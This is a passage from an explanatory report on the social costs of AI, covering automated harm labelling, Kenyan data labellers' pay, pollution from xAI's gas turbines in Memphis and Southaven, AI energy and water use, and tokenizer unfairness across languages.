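Developers can avoid much of the human exposure to harmful text by having a model judge it. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. A model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then compares pairs of answers and picks the less harmful one. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices, so nobody has to rank thousands of harmful answers by hand.

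Some people still have to read harmful text to check that the model judges well. Suppose a developer needs labels for 100,000 passages, and a person can label 150 in a shift. Labelling them all by hand would take about 667 shifts. If a model labels them and people recheck 2%, the rechecking takes about 13 shifts. This cuts both people's exposure and their paid work by 98%. Human labellers will probably be needed longest for languages that models handle badly, as some models did with Konkani in the tests for caste bias.

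Automation is therefore good for people who would never have taken the job and could be bad for those who depend on it. When Sama withdrew in 2022, for reasons unrelated to AI feedback, the labellers likewise stopped reading about abuse and lost income. A company that automates the work could offset the lost income with severance pay or safer tasks at the same wage. It has no obvious commercial reason to do so, especially if another company employs the labellers.

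### Are the jobs better than the alternatives?

Defenders of outsourcing argue that labelling gives people work they prefer to their other options. Sama claimed to have helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty, and some of its labellers objected when the OpenAI project ended. Opponents of making client companies liable say that foreign firms would then move the jobs elsewhere.

The pay was not clearly better than in other office work. Kenya had no general minimum wage at the time, but a receptionist in Nairobi was entitled to at least $1.52 an hour, more than a junior labeller took home. The comparison is slightly unfair to Sama if the receptionist's figure is before tax. Still, a legal minimum does not help someone who cannot find a receptionist's job, and the workers were probably the best judges of their own options.

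Even if the job left every labeller better off, its terms could still be unfair. Suppose a worker's next best option pays $1 an hour, and the client would pay up to $10 an hour for her labour rather than go without the filter. Any wage in between leaves both better off than no deal, so her accepting $1.40 does not show that $1.40 is fair rather than $5. Her acceptance is also weaker evidence of fairness if she did not know how the work would affect her, which is hard to predict before spending months reading about abuse.

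The warning about lost jobs is harder to answer. Sama's collapse seems to support it, since the company blamed lawsuits. But Sama had also lost its contract with Meta seven months earlier. A client is unlikely to leave Kenya over a 12% price increase, but might leave over unlimited liability for a contractor's conduct. Common minimum terms across many countries would give clients less reason to move. The ILO treaty could eventually provide some of these terms, but the United States, where OpenAI and Meta are based, voted against it.

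## Memphis: the pollution and energy use of AI data centres

AI models need a lot of electricity, and people who live near the power plants breathe the pollution. No test of a model's fairness covers these people or the Kenyan labellers. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI built two data centres for its chatbot, Grok. The local grid could not supply enough power in time, so the company brought in gas turbines. xAI is now part of SpaceX and also uses the name SpaceXAI.

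### Colossus 1 and Boxtown

The first data centre, Colossus 1, opened in 2024 in a former Electrolux factory in south-west Memphis. According to TIME's *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (2025), the city's utility offered 50 megawatts, but xAI wanted about three times as much. xAI installed 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 421 megawatts and ran them without air permits. The mayor said only 15 were in use, but environmentalists with thermal cameras found heat coming from 33.

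Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog and fine particles in the air. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, can aggravate asthma. An estimate based on the manufacturers' figures, rather than on measurements, puts the 35 turbines' potential emissions at between 1,200 and 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

The nearest neighbourhood, Boxtown, began as a community of freed slaves after the Civil War. It is still mostly Black, with a median income of $37,000, and has had heavy industry nearby for decades. A 2013 study put the cancer rate in south-west Memphis at four times the national average, and Memphis ranks second among US cities for emergency visits for asthma. xAI did not cause these health problems, but the same extra pollution is more dangerous to people whose lungs are already damaged.

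Researchers disagree about how much pollution Colossus 1 added. At TIME's request, a team at the University of Tennessee compared satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide from before and after June 2024. The average had risen by only 3%, but the peak had risen by 79% close to the data centre and by 9% in Boxtown. A peak depends on a few extreme readings, and the team said a nearby power plant and traffic might have contributed.

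In The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, University of Memphis researchers report little change in air pollution. Their computer model predicted about 1% more fine particles in a place that already exceeded the national limit. Satellite readings showed no significant change in particles, and two days of air sampling roughly matched the model. But the model relied on emissions figures supplied by xAI, and the satellite comparison did not cover nitrogen dioxide, the pollutant that had worried the other team.

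The city's own tests found the air safe. They covered three places over two 12-hour periods and did not measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog. One critic told MLK50, a Memphis newsroom, that testers would not find high pollution if the wind was blowing in a different direction. None of this evidence is strong enough to show whether Colossus 1 seriously harmed its neighbours. The neighbourhoods closest to it had no permanent air monitors.

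### The temporary power plant in Southaven

Colossus 2, the larger data centre, is in Whitehaven, another part of Memphis. Its power comes from a site about 1.5 kilometres away in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that trailer-mounted turbines counted as "mobile sources", and so needed no air permit, if each stayed for no more than 12 months.

The fleet then grew quickly. It had at least 27 turbines by April 2026, according to a lawsuit, and 59 by July, according to Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026). Later that month, the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* listed 69, with a total capacity of about 1,770 megawatts. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* points out that this rivals the state's largest power plants.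 Residents also told Gaffney that a constant drone keeps their children awake.

The 12-month limit applies to each turbine rather than to the site. If a company replaces each turbine after a year, it can run a large power plant indefinitely without any turbine exceeding the limit.

Only 14 of the 69 turbines had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), a control that uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. In March 2026, Mississippi issued a permit for a permanent plant of 41 turbines on the same site and required SCR on all of them. Supply problems delayed construction, so xAI kept using the temporary fleet.

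Under the July 2026 order, xAI may not add more temporary turbines and must retire the existing ones by set dates. The state let 13 of the 14 turbines with selective catalytic reduction (SCR) stay past their 12-month limit, until the end of 2026, because they could meet the permanent plant's limits. Most of the turbines without SCR arrived later, so their 12 months end later too. The order's schedule leaves 42 turbines on site in January 2027, none of them with SCR, so the cleanest turbines will leave before most of those that pollute more.

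### Measured and modelled pollution

The evidence is much better for Southaven than for Colossus 1. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide in the air above the turbines. They took the amount within 5 kilometres and subtracted the amount above similar places 10 to 20 kilometres away, to remove changes that affected the whole region. They then compared each reading from 2026 with readings from the same hour and day in the two previous years, to remove the effect of the seasons.

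From April to July 2026, the difference in nitrogen dioxide between the two areas grew by about half the earlier average near the turbines. No other place among the 656 US urban locations compared had such an unusual increase. The extra nitrogen dioxide also increased as the turbine fleet grew, and it spread downwind. The two nearest power plants would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce it.

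The amount the turbines emitted is harder to work out. Qiang and colleagues calculated it from the types of turbine and how much each one ran. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) estimated it from the size of the plume and the wind speed.

| Figure | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Nitrogen dioxide above the site, April to July 2026** | Satellite measurement | Up by about half |
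| **Nitrogen oxides emitted, after February 2026** | Estimate from the plume (Gauld and colleagues) | 870 kg an hour |
| **Nitrogen oxides emitted, April to July 2026** | Calculation from turbine types and use (Qiang and colleagues) | 216 kg an hour |
| **Nitrogen oxides from the 41 permanent turbines** | Limits in the permit | 47 kg an hour |
| **Premature deaths per year** | Model that assumes 216 kg an hour | About 4.4 |

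The two emissions estimates differ by a factor of four, and the slightly different periods they cover are unlikely to explain all of the difference. Gauld and colleagues tested their method on seven power plants with monitors in their chimneys and found that its results were too low, so they multiplied their Southaven estimate by 1.78. Without this correction, their estimate would be 489 kg an hour, still more than twice the other figure.

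The 870 figure may also be too high. It implies that turbines without SCR emit at least 0.93 kg per megawatt-hour, and more if they don't all run at full power the whole time. Tests of two similar turbines elsewhere found less than 0.4 kg. Monitors in the Southaven chimneys would settle the question, but the state's order requires emissions tests only for the 14 turbines with SCR.

The estimate of 4.4 deaths comes from a model, not from identified deaths. It covers only fine particles that form from nitrogen oxides, so it leaves out asthma caused by nitrogen dioxide and the effects of smog. Using a more recent study of how particles affect health would nearly double the estimate. If the turbines emit 870 kg an hour and deaths rise in proportion, the estimate would be about 18 deaths.

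### Who breathes the pollution

About 116,000 people live in the area where satellites found a marked increase in nitrogen dioxide. Two-thirds of them are in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorised the turbines. The area's population is 76% Black, compared with 52% in the county that contains Memphis and 33% in the county that contains Southaven. More than a quarter of residents live below the poverty line. Asthma was already common. The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* reports that estimated asthma rates exceed the county's in 27 of the 28 census tracts within five miles.

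The modelled deaths are spread differently, because fine particles form over hours and travel a long way. Half of the deaths occur more than about 150 kilometres from the site. Tennessee has 35% of them, Mississippi 18% and other states the rest.

Moving the plant to empty countryside would therefore reduce nitrogen dioxide in majority-Black neighbourhoods, but many of the deaths from particles would still happen. Fitting SCR to the turbines that lack it would address both problems. Qiang and colleagues estimate that it would prevent 88% of the deaths.

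Whether SCR is worth its cost depends on how many years of benefits are counted and for whom. On a new turbine used for 30 years, it prevents damage worth about 1.5 times its cost. Over a single year at one site, the benefit is about 0.18 times the cost. If Mississippi counted only harm to its own residents, the benefit would be less than 0.3 times the cost even over 30 years. A regulator that considers only one state and one temporary stay can therefore conclude that SCR isn't worth its cost, and the regulator at the turbine's next site can conclude the same.

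### The lawsuit and the position in late 2026

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. It wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In June, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that shutting off power to Colossus 2 would threaten national security, partly because the Pentagon uses Grok.

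On 19 October, the court refused a Justice Department bid to end the case, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the lawsuit.

On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt from permits as mobile sources and that Mississippi's view did not bind the court. The ruling is a serious setback for xAI, which had relied on the regulator's letter, but it only lets the case continue. It does not impose penalties or require xAI to switch off any turbines. The company told the Memphis Flyer that it would remove all the temporary turbines by July 2027, and the permanent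 plant is still under construction.

### The case for the data centres

Memphis has lost people and employers, and Tennessee does not tax wages, so local governments depend heavily on property tax. xAI did not ask for a tax discount on the Colossus 1 site. The project's supporters expected it to bring the city at least $25 million in property tax a year. The mayor proposed spending a quarter of xAI's property tax within five miles of its data centres, including on roads and home repairs. That quarter would be about $6 million a year if the supporters' projection is right.

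xAI also agreed to pay for renovations at four schools. It was spending $35 million on an electricity substation and $80 million on a plant to recycle waste water, according to Fortune (2025). Other large users agreed to take the recycled water too, which would reduce demand on the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. The chamber of commerce says that xAI is attracting other employers, but it also counts xAI as its biggest investor.

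State representative Justin Pearson, whose district includes Boxtown, called the tax plan a bribe. He thinks residents should not have to accept pollution to get their potholes filled. He has a point about procedure as well as health, because xAI signed non-disclosure agreements with the utility and others, and one city council member learned of the project from the news.

The benefits of a data centre could justify having one without justifying turbines that lack SCR. Qiang and colleagues estimate that SCR on new turbines costs roughly $14,000 per metric ton of nitrogen oxides removed over 30 years. By their emissions estimate, SCR would need to remove about 1,700 tons a year from the fleet's exhaust, which would cost about $24 million. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so a site of nearly 1,000 megawatts might earn $10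 billion, and SCR would cost about a quarter of one per cent of that. Fitting SCR to existing turbines for a single year would cost several times more, but still little compared with the revenue. Going without SCR mainly saved the company time, and the neighbours had no say in whether that was worth the pollution.

### How much energy and water AI uses

Early research on AI's environmental impact looked mostly at training. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated that one unusually large search for a better model design had emitted as much carbon dioxide as five cars over their lifetimes. Many people wrongly cited this figure as the emissions from training an ordinary model. Patterson and colleagues (2021) calculated from Google's records that the actual search had emitted about 88 times less.

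*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked who bears the environmental harm from large language models. It pointed out that people in the Maldives and Sudan face floods as the climate changes, while developers build these models mainly for English speakers. This argument has held up better than the five-car comparison because it does not depend on how much carbon one training run emits.

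More recently, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Google, 2025) estimated energy and water use per prompt rather than in total. It put the median text prompt to the Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours and 0.26 millilitres of water. The energy figure includes idle machines and cooling but not training, the internet connection or the user's device. The water figure covers cooling at the data centre but not the water that power stations use. The median is also a poor guide to long tasks, which can use far more.

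A billion such prompts a day would use 240 megawatt-hours, or an average of 10 megawatts, about 1% of what Colossus 2 needs. Short text answers alone cannot explain why companies are building such large data centres. Training, long tasks for AI agents, and images and video use far more energy, and companies are also building for demand they expect later.

All US data centres together used about 4.7% of the country's electricity in 2024 and are projected to use between 9.5% and 15.3% by 2030, according to figures that Qiang and colleagues cite. These figures include ordinary computing, such as email and video streaming, as well as AI.

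Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres used about 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, mostly for cooling. Generating their electricity used roughly another 800 billion litres. A report that counts only cooling can therefore leave out more than nine-tenths of the water used.

### When fairness needs more computing

A language model processes text in tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. Developers choose the tokens from a large sample of text, and common English words usually get one each. Words in a language that is rare in the sample break into many small pieces. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

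If a sentence takes three times as many tokens in another language as in English, a model needs roughly three times as much computation to read or write it. If a million English prompts used 240 kilowatt-hours, the same prompts in the other language would use about 720. An operator that wants to serve speakers of both languages equally well has to use the extra electricity, and users who pay by the token pay three times as much for the same help.

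Developers can fix much of this by choosing better tokens. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it published the number of tokens that one short greeting took before and after it changed its tokeniser, the program that splits the text:

| Language | Tokens before | Tokens after | Compared with English before | Compared with English after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 27 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| **Hindi** | 90 | 31 | 3.3 times | 1.3 times |
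| **Gujarati** | 145 | 33 | 5.4 times | 1.4 times |
| **Telugu** | 159 | 45 | 5.9 times | 1.9 times |

One greeting is a small test, but the direction of the effect is clear. The change made the model fairer to Indian users and reduced the computing needed for each sentence. English speakers were no worse off, since their sentence became shorter too.

Testing for bias also uses electricity, though very little. The study of financial advice in India used 39,150 prompts on nine models, which makes about 352,000 answers. At 0.24 watt-hours each, they would use about 85 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in three days. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses that much in a third of a second. Long answers from large models could use 100 times as much electricity, which the same data centre would use in about 30 seconds.

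Correcting bias can take just as little computing. Amsterdam reweighted about 3,400 past cases and retrained a small model, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. Retraining a large language model from scratch to make it fairer would take a lot of computing, but developers usually adjust an existing model instead. Fairness adds a lot of computing only when it means giving many more people a service they did not have, such as a good model for Telugu speakers. Objecting to that computing means objecting to those people using AI at all, which would be odd without also objecting to English speakers using it.

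### AI and the Sustainable Development Goals

The United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals cover matters such as poverty, health, equality and climate, and contain 169 targets. For *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020), experts looked for published evidence that AI could help or hinder each target. They found evidence that it could help with 134 and hinder 59.

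| Type of target | AI could help | AI could hinder |
|---|---|---|
| **Society** | 67 | 31 |
| **Economy** | 42 | 20 |
| **Environment** | 25 | 8 |

These numbers don't show that AI does more good than harm, though people sometimes read them that way. Some targets appear in both columns, because AI can help and hinder the same target. A target counts once in a column whether the effect is tiny or enormous, and researchers may be more likely to publish on what AI can do than on what it damages. The study also came out before ChatGPT and gigawatt data centres.

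Adding up targets also hides the problem in Memphis. A model trained at Colossus might count towards health by helping a hospital in another country, while the turbines count against it by making asthma worse in Whitehaven. The benefit to the hospital's patients does not compensate Whitehaven's residents unless somebody arranges for it to.

### What an environmental standard should measure

The EU's AI Act calls for standards to improve how companies report and reduce the energy that AI systems use. The committee behind the draft bias standard has a separate project on guidelines and metrics for AI's environmental impact. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy consumption.

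Energy use is useful to measure, but it would not have revealed the problem in Southaven. Suppose two companies each use 100,000 megawatt-hours to train identical models. One uses turbines with SCR, which emit about 0.04 kg of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, and the other uses turbines without it, which emit about 0.46 kg. Both would report the same energy use, but the first would emit 4 tons of nitrogen oxides and the second 46. A standard would have to require companies to also report the source of their power, its local pollution and the number of people living nearby.

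Carbon dioxide needs its own figure as well, since SCR doesn't reduce it. A company could clean up the air in Whitehaven and still add as much to climate change as before. Wind, solar or nuclear power would reduce both kinds of pollution, but a new plant or grid connection can take years, and xAI was not willing to wait.

More efficient models use less energy per answer, but total energy use may not fall. Google reported that the energy for its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Total electricity use can still rise if people send 50 times as many prompts, or if companies use the saved energy to train larger models. Efficiency also does not determine where a company puts its turbines. xAI had good commercial reasons to choose the first Memphis site, because it was industrial land with an empty factory, near a power plant and a wastewater facility. Such places often have poor neighbourhoods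 next to them because of earlier decisions about where to put industry. A company can therefore add to a racial disparity just by looking for a convenient site, just as a model can learn one from its training data.
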